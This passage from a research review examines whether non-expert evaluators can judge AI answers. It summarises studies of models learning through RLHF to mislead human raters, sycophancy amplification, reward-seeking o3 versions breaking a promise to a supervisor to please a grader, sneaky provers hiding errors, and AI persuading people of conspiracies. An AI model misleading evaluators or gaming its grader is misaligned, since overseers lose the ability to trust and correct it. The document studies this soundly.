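The studies so far treat the experts' verdicts as the standard. In *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) could compare experts' predictions with an outside result, the movement of share prices. Five finance professionals and eight finance students read neutral summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. They then read an analysis written by either GPT-4 or a professional analyst, which argued for one side, and could change their prediction.

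| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction after GPT-4's text | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Changed prediction after the analyst's text | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| How convincing GPT-4's analysis was (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 2.80 |
| How convincing the analyst's text was (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.48 |
| Correct predictions before reading the analysis | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| Correct predictions afterwards | 45.8% | 44.7% |

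Students found GPT-4's text more convincing than the analysts' text, but professionals found it less convincing. GPT-4's text still changed about a quarter of the professionals' predictions. The professionals changed their predictions more often when the researchers had GPT-4 promote a share instead of analysing it. The three professionals with over ten years' experience changed their predictions less often, 15.6% of the time for GPT-4's text overall.

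The professionals rated the texts differently from the students but predicted no better. This does not count heavily against the professionals, because three-day price movements are hard for anyone to predict. The researchers also chose the 75 cases because a forecasting program changed its prediction after reading the analysis, so the texts were probably more persuasive than usual. The result is still a good reason to look for an outside check before assuming that experts are right when their ratings differ from non-experts'.

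Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. If a study reveals who wrote each answer, some of the gap between physicians' and laypeople's ratings could therefore come from attitudes toward the source rather than the content of the answers.

### Missing knowledge or different standards?

Two experts may disagree because one has made a mistake, or because the instructions allow both verdicts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using political texts not written by AI. Thirteen AI models followed written rules to label the texts, for instance as being about fiscal policy or not. The researchers picked the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. For two such labelling tasks, they gave these texts to five subject experts,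 to crowd workers, and to three doctoral students in political science (the researchers themselves).

| Share of labels that matched | Texts the AI models agreed on | Texts that divided the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| An expert and a doctoral student | 90% | 56% |
| An expert and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

On texts where the models disagreed, crowd workers matched an expert about as often as a second expert did. On the clear texts, they matched an expert 68% of the time, compared with 93% for a second expert. A lack of specialist knowledge can explain little of this gap, because the doctoral students, who were not specialists in these topics, came within three points of the experts. The crowd workers may have lacked general training in political science or paid less attention.

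The exact percentages could easily change, because they come from only five experts and a few texts. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a text has no right label, since half the experts can get a hard question wrong. Nakamura and colleagues support their explanation with another test. For a task on which they had agreed poorly, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. They had learned little about politics in between, so much of the earlier disagreement must have come from unclear rules.

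Clearer rules would help less with the paragraph about the screening test. Even if two evaluators agreed on what "accurate" means, one who had never heard of base rates would still approve the paragraph. Explaining base rates to her should change her mind. A difference in standards, like the one between the mathematicians who disagreed about the calculus proof, is harder to resolve.

Few comparisons of experts and non-experts can separate these causes, because most of them changed more than the evaluators' knowledge.

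| Study | Same texts for both groups? | Same question for both groups? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, 0-to-6 scale | Yes | Yes | More ratings per sentence from professionals |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Similar | Source documents for crowd workers, longer explanations from experts |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Yes | No | Twice as many laypeople as physicians |
| Chi, Ganesan and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | Simpler wording for laypeople |
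| Prakash and colleagues | Partly | No | Personal experience of abuse among non-experts |

The comparisons by Freitag and colleagues and by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues are the most informative, because experts and non-experts judged the same texts under nearly the same conditions. Neither study measured what each evaluator knew, so differences in attention could explain part of the gap in each. The texts in the medical studies take more subject knowledge to judge, but those studies give weaker evidence of how much of the gap comes from lacking that knowledge.

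To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, researchers would need at least two experts and several non-experts to answer the same factual question about the same text, with the same documents and plenty of time. They would then measure how much less often a non-expert agrees with an expert than two experts agree with each other. If two physicians agree on 80% of answers and a layperson agrees with a physician on 70%, the gap is 10 points, not the 30 points between the layperson and perfect agreement. The experts would also need to discuss the answers they disagreed on, to find out whether one had overlooked an error or both answers were defensible.

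## What happens when a model is trained on feedback from evaluators who cannot check it?

How much harm non-experts' ratings do in training depends on which mistakes remain after the developer combines many ratings, and on how training on them changes the model. A developer therefore can't predict the harm just from how far non-experts' ratings differ from experts'.

### Random and shared errors

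Suppose 11 evaluators independently judge a wrong answer, and the developer goes with the majority. The majority accepts the answer about 25% of the time if each evaluator has a 0.4 probability of accepting it, and about 75% of the time if that probability is 0.6. With 101 evaluators, the figures are about 2% and 98%, in line with Condorcet's jury theorem.

Occasional lapses of attention mostly produce random errors, which a majority vote can correct. But people who have never heard of base rates all make the same error on the paragraph about the screening test, because they all lack the same fact. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about stressful working conditions, whose effect on ratings it proposes to test but has not yet measured. If something shifts raters' judgements in the same direction for long enough, the shift survives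 averaging even when the raters judge independently.

If the raters' errors are also correlated, each extra rating adds less information. The average of n ratings with a correlation of ρ between every pair is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. For 11 ratings and a correlation of 0.3, that is fewer than three.

Even careless errors may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets pushed the ratings in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is largely a question of values, so this is only weak evidence about the effects of missing knowledge, but it is a reason to check whether errors cancel out before assuming that they do.

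### How training enlarges a shared error

Random errors do limited damage to a reward model. If evaluators prefer a true answer to a false one 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores the true answer about 2.2 points higher. If a faulty interface then reverses 20% of their choices at random, the true answer wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead shrinks to about 1.0, but it still has the higher score.

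If a misconception makes 60% of evaluators prefer the false answer, the false answer leads by about 0.4 points. More comparisons would only measure this lead more precisely.

A lead of 0.4 sounds harmless, but the next stage of training can enlarge its effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this stage, including the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With only two possible answers, this means

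new odds of the false answer = old odds × e^(β × its lead).

If 60% of evaluators prefer the false answer, a model that starts by giving it 20% of the time would give it 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. By the same calculation, a true answer that 60% of evaluators preferred would also become more frequent, so which answer the majority favours matters most.

Shapira and colleagues apply this analysis to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. When β is small, training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Such differences in score were common in their computational experiments, and the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. An evaluator who shares the user's misconception has no reason to prefer the correction, though people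 may also prefer agreement when they know the belief is false.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gave the false answer once in 1,000 attempts, the same lead of 0.4 at β = 5 would raise that to about 8 in 1,000. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous on questions where the starting model's answers already vary.

### What an approval is worth

Developers also ask evaluators to mark single answers as right or wrong. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f their false positive rate. The share of approved answers that are correct is

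ca / (ca + (1 − c)f).

Suppose 60 of every 100 answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 48 correct and 16 wrong answers, so 75% of the approved answers are correct. If they approve 64% of the wrong answers instead, about 26 wrong answers are approved and the share falls to 65%.

Total approvals rise from 64 to about 74, although the model is no more accurate than before. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

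### Cues that stand in for knowledge

An evaluator who has to rate a claim she can't check can fall back on features she can see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied the effect of a confident tone. They first had crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and had other workers score the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

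The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, without telling the crowd workers. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

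Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. The comparison of error rates is stronger evidence, though the researchers who set the standard had also designed the experiment and were not specialists in every text's subject.

Length and references can have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics evaluate answers by four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward dense text and large numbers of references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One question was about how a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education had changed. Gemini correctly answered that the charter does not exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected to the list.

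That study had three evaluators and no comparison group, so it can illustrate the problem but can't measure it. The evaluators also had the means to check, since they could have looked up the charter.

A much larger set of votes comes from Search Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from AI models that search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12,000 votes using a Bradley–Terry model with added features such as answer length. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had an estimated effect of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost the same effect, 0.273. At either value, a one-unit lead on the researchers' scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

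These are correlations, so something else about answers with many citations may have attracted voters. But if voters had regularly opened the cited pages, irrelevant citations would probably have helped an answer much less than supporting ones.

Researchers seem to respond differently to citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that on a similar website for questions about scientific literature, the effect of citation count was 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made on that website. It separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer draws on different sources. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in diversity raised it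 by 1.8 points.

Knowledge is one possible reason for the difference between researchers and the public. Another is that SciArena puts all answers into a standard format and gives competing models the same documents, which removes some of the differences that voters on Search Arena could see. Citations can also matter a great deal in judgements of scientific text. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations was almost decisive when evaluators compared literature reviews. In one of its examples, the losing review had five citations, and having so few may well be a real fault in a literature review.

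Cues like these can be useful before training. Suppose that 70% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones sound confident, and an evaluator approves every confident answer. If 60% of all answers are correct, 72% of the answers she approves are correct. If training on her approvals then makes 90% of both correct and wrong answers sound confident, her approval rate rises from 58% to 90%, but only 60% of the answers she approves are correct, which is no better than choosing at random.

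### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something like this happens with real evaluators. They used tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts that Bowman's experiment also used. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. For the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

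Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers by anonymous AI models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

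| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programming task, while the models barely improved at either task. In programming, the approval rate and the share of wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

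On the reading task, training with the task-specific reward also raised the false positive rate above 50%. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and evaluators judged independently, a majority vote of 11 evaluators would have accepted about 27% of the wrong answers before this training and about 85% afterwards. Adding evaluators would therefore have reduced these errors before training but increased them afterwards.

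The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as they had before. They used the full three minutes for each reading question, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the evaluators' own tests.

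A control run suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. When the researchers used the same general method to train models on the true answers, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less.

### Knowledge, access or time?

A lack of background knowledge explains very little of this result. The reading evaluators were fluent in English and had the passage, but three minutes is far too little time to read about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The gold labels came from people with no time limit, and an evaluator given an afternoon would probably have got most of the answers right.

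The programming students knew Python and could run the code. Only some had experience of competitive programming, so the others may have lacked knowledge that would have helped. Wen and colleagues did not compare the two groups, and they acknowledge that they did not study how evaluators' ability affects the result.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found a separate problem with the training. Neither the model nor the reward model had the full passage during training on the reading task. The model saw only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not tell whether the argument was true.

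Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages explains most of the improvement.

They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluations, so they did not measure whether the corrected model would mislead people less. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that training.

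Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

Their defence is reasonable for the reward model, because a hurried rater's verdicts may well depend on how an argument sounds. It is weaker for the language model, which could not have learned to answer correctly from text that lacked the answer. Their paper also described the training as standard practice and did not mention that the passages were missing. The increases in false positives do measure what evaluators accepted, but they are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback gives models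 an incentive to mislead.

The experiment is still relevant to evaluators with knowledge gaps, because a model learns the same thing from a verdict based on how an answer looks, whether the evaluator had no time to check the answer or did not know enough to. The remedy would differ, though. Chandna and colleagues could give the reward model the missing passage, but a rater who has never heard of base rates isn't missing a document that someone could supply.

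A reward model may sometimes make up for what its raters did not know. In the corrected experiment, a reward model trained on votes by ordinary visitors favoured correct answers once it was given the passage. However, the questions required only careful reading. A misconception that most of the raters shared would be harder to correct.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn habits that earn approval without having any idea who is rating it. More recent research has examined whether models also learn to act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader in their study is an automatic program, so their findings don't directly concern human evaluators.

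Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then followed the preference it attributed to the grader, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

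They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
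| Believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

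The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to all authority. The trend was clear for short programming problems and for the task with the promise, but it was weaker and less consistent for two other kinds of task, and the researchers do not know why.

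Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves differently when cues suggest that a non-expert will grade it. If reward-seeking extends to human evaluators, a model might give a correct but unwelcome answer when cues suggest that a physician will check it, and a more pleasing wrong one when they suggest a layperson will. A developer who had physicians check a sample of answers could then find few errors even though the model misleads everyone else. To detect this, the developer would have to remove any cues that reveal which answers the physicians will check.

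## Do explanations and critiques from an AI help non-experts judge?

A developer who cannot find a physician for every medical answer could have an AI help the evaluators who are available. The AI might explain an answer, list its flaws or reply to questions about it. An evaluator who had never heard of base rates could then learn about them while reading the paragraph about the screening test.

She can judge this help only with the same knowledge she brought to the paragraph. Suppose one AI tells her that the paragraph ignores how rare the disease is. Another tells her that the paragraph is right, because any result from a 99% accurate test has a 99% chance of being correct. The second explanation is false, but it is simpler and agrees with what she already believed.

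### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques, each alleging a flaw in a text. The texts were short summaries of one aspect of a story, news article or Wikipedia page, such as a story's setting. Paid evaluators listed every flaw they could find, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

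Critiques could also lead people to report flaws that aren't there. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the flaws that evaluators listed without AI help to be valid, compared with 71% with it. But evaluators listed more flaws with help. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which means that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. Evaluators edited only 15% of the critiques they used.

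In one summary, soldiers come to take away a girl's mother, but in the story they take her father. A critique pointed this out, and anyone could confirm it by finding the sentence in the story. Saunders and colleagues had told evaluators to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques probably made up for skipped reading rather than missing knowledge.

The researchers had first tried critiques on the usual RLHF task of choosing the better of two answers. Critiques written by people made evaluators significantly more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from chance. The correct choice was defined as the combined verdict of five unaided people, so an evaluator who acted on a critique revealing a flaw that most of the five had missed would have been marked wrong.

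### Critiques of programs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on a task that takes training. They paid contractors to hide bugs in Python programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the programs, as did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

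McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why. They think the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments, and the next was that they sometimes lacked relevant knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. Some bugs were also hard to find. The researchers ranked these reasons by impression and did not measure them, but the ranking suggests that even experienced programmers had knowledge gaps on some of the programs.

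Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors but contained more false or trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT alone, these contractors caught about as many bugs and made fewer such complaints, so their main contribution was to remove bad comments.

Reviewers had to be able to tell which of CriticGPT's comments were bad. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, so it checked that a file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT warned that users could get around the check with a similarly named folder or with a symlink, a file that redirects to another location. The first problem is visible from the folder names, since "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir". But a reviewer who had never heard of symlinks would have to look them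 up or run a test before judging the warning about them.

The researchers faced the same problem when they trained CriticGPT, because the contractors who rated its critiques might struggle to verify obscure claims. This was one reason they planted bugs in programs, since a contractor who already knows where a bug is can easily tell whether a critique has found it. Contractors agreed less about which critiques were better on programs without a planted bug, and a critic trained only on those ratings performed much worse.

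CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of which were not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the contractors judging those answers had just read its critique.

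False complaints in critiques can cancel out the benefit of catching more errors. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They judge 72 answers correctly. If critiques make them stricter, so that they approve 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of approved answers that are correct rises from 75% to 82%. But they reject 24 correct answers instead of 12, and judge only 68 answers correctly overall.

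McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed bugs and false complaints would be best for training. They also warned that AI critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. If every evaluator of an answer reads the same false complaint, a majority vote may not correct the error.

### Answers written to be checked

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Such answers must be more than coherent, because a coherent text can still be false. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an output legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error.

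One study used school mathematics problems with known answers. When a model was trained only to reach the right answer, it became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write for a reader. The training went through several rounds, each with two steps:

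1. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

In each new round, the verifier also learned from the solutions of earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

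The helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and people became faster and better at judging them. By the end, people could judge them as well as they had judged solutions from the starting model, which had solved fewer problems. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax.

Meanwhile, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. The same model wrote both the helpful and the sneaky solutions, under different instructions, so the training that made its helpful solutions easier to check also taught it to hide errors better.

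The people in these tests presumably knew enough arithmetic but were short of time, so the results don't show that this training helps people who lack background knowledge. They do show that solutions written for a weak verifier, here about a thousandth of the size of the larger model, can also be easier for people to judge. A verifier that knew little medicine might lead a model to spell out the steps a layperson needs, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this. When they made the verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to judge, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. The method also needs problems with known answers.

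### Questioning the AI

An evaluator who can talk to an AI can follow up on its first explanation. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to the AI did better on specialist exam questions than either people or the AI alone. Participants said they tested the AI by asking for definitions and single facts before asking about the question as a whole, turning each option into a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the AI would contradict itself.

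However, people could have reached their score of 75.4% without testing the AI at all. Take someone who knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Each question had four options, so her score alone is k + (1 − k)/4, and the 57.2% that people averaged alone means that k is about 0.43. Now suppose that she takes the AI's word on the other 57% of questions. When the researchers simply asked the AI each question, it was right 57.2% of the time, so she would score

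0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

That is almost exactly what the participants scored with help. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the AI does no worse on the other questions. On the timed questions about a story, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%. They may have done better because they could check the AI's quotations against the story.

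Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations went with more wrong answers, which fits this account. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same task, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The story questions showed no significant difference. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the long conversations may not have caused the mistakes.

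Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning worked. Evaluators would not have this feedback on questions nobody has answered yet. The feedback seems to have mattered little, because participants barely improved between the first and second halves of the task.

A greater concern for training is that people's average confidence in their exam answers rose from 54% when they worked alone to 80% with the AI. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. A developer who kept only the most confident verdicts would still have trained on many wrong ones.

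### When people have little knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues designed a new study to reduce the influence of what participants already knew, using questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to search the web.

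People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI. This was significantly less than the AI's own 75%, which they could have matched by always agreeing with it. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI got wrong, but their overall score implies that they also missed about 100 of the 576 it got right.

The researchers read the 72 conversations in which participants avoided the AI's mistake. In 20 of them, the AI supported the right answer, although it had given the wrong one before the experiment. In 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. People would have fewer contradictions to find if a model made the same mistake consistently.

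Verdicts from people who score lower than the AI can still be informative as feedback. An evaluator who always agreed with this AI would score 75%, but her approval would carry no information. The participants agreed with about 82% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so their agreement raised the chance that an answer was right from 75% to about 80%. This gain is small, given that each question took them about seven minutes.

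Half of the participants began by reading two arguments from the AI, one for each option, in a simple form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the gain from talking to the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming. But the probabilities this group gave were further from the truth on average, because the others trusted an AI that was usually right.

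These participants had little time and no independent sources. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then searched for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included finding the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

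| Second study | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research guidance | 73% |
| Ten people with a web search and no AI | 73% |

The guidance made no significant difference. It may have been too weak to test the idea fairly, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggested searches would help a non-expert find the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without. In the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for most correct answers and changed the instructions, the two groups did about equally well.

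The ten people without AI were not part of the randomised comparison, and their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do just as well without AI, but the two top scores show that a skilled searcher could answer most of these questions.

Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. Similarly, an evaluator who finds the 99% accuracy figure in the manufacturer's leaflet could become surer of the screening paragraph, even though the leaflet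 doesn't support the paragraph's conclusion.

The models in these studies are old. GPT-3.5 and this version of GPT-4 date from 2023, and Bowman and colleagues' assistant from 2022. A current model would answer more of the questions correctly and probably explain its answers better, but greater accuracy also makes it harder for a non-expert to improve on the model. If the model is right on a share c of questions with two options, a person beats it only if

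(1 − c) × (share of wrong answers she rejects) > c × (share of right answers she rejects).

If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who rejects half of its wrong answers gains 2.5 percentage points, but she loses all of that if she also rejects 3% of its right answers. Participants in the first study rejected about 18% of the right answers.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Everyone in the second study's main comparison saw an AI explanation, so that study can't show how explanations compare with evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with 80 online participants, 16 in each version of the experiment. Participants judged whether claims were true. The claims were based on Wikipedia, and other people had written them to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten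 paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on those paragraphs.

| Accuracy of participants | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| With Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| With ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

ChatGPT's explanations and the paragraphs raised accuracy about equally, but participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, participants with its explanation did worse than those with no help.

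Participants agreed with 87% of the correct explanations and 65% of the wrong ones, close to the 82% and 63% in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Many said an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Another common reason for agreeing was that they knew nothing about the topic and therefore trusted ChatGPT. This is direct evidence that a lack of knowledge can lead people to accept an explanation, though it is self-reported.

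Showing the paragraphs alongside the explanation reduced this over-reliance, as did showing an explanation for each side, but people did no better with either than with the paragraphs alone.

Some bad explanations are easy to reject without any background. The researchers asked ChatGPT to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT cited the planet's 14 known moons as evidence, but a reader needs no astronomy to see that 14 is more than 13. It also concluded that more than one spacecraft had visited Neptune because people had proposed future missions. A careful reader can reject that too, since a proposed mission has not happened yet. If ChatGPT had instead invented the name and date of a second visit, a reader without other sources could not have checked it.

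Newer models can also argue persuasively for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Several leading models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People whose AI argued for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI.

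Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments. People forming an opinion in a conversation may also be less careful than evaluators who are paid to check an answer. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat an evaluator's trust in an explanation as evidence that the explanation is true.

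### People and AI across many experiments

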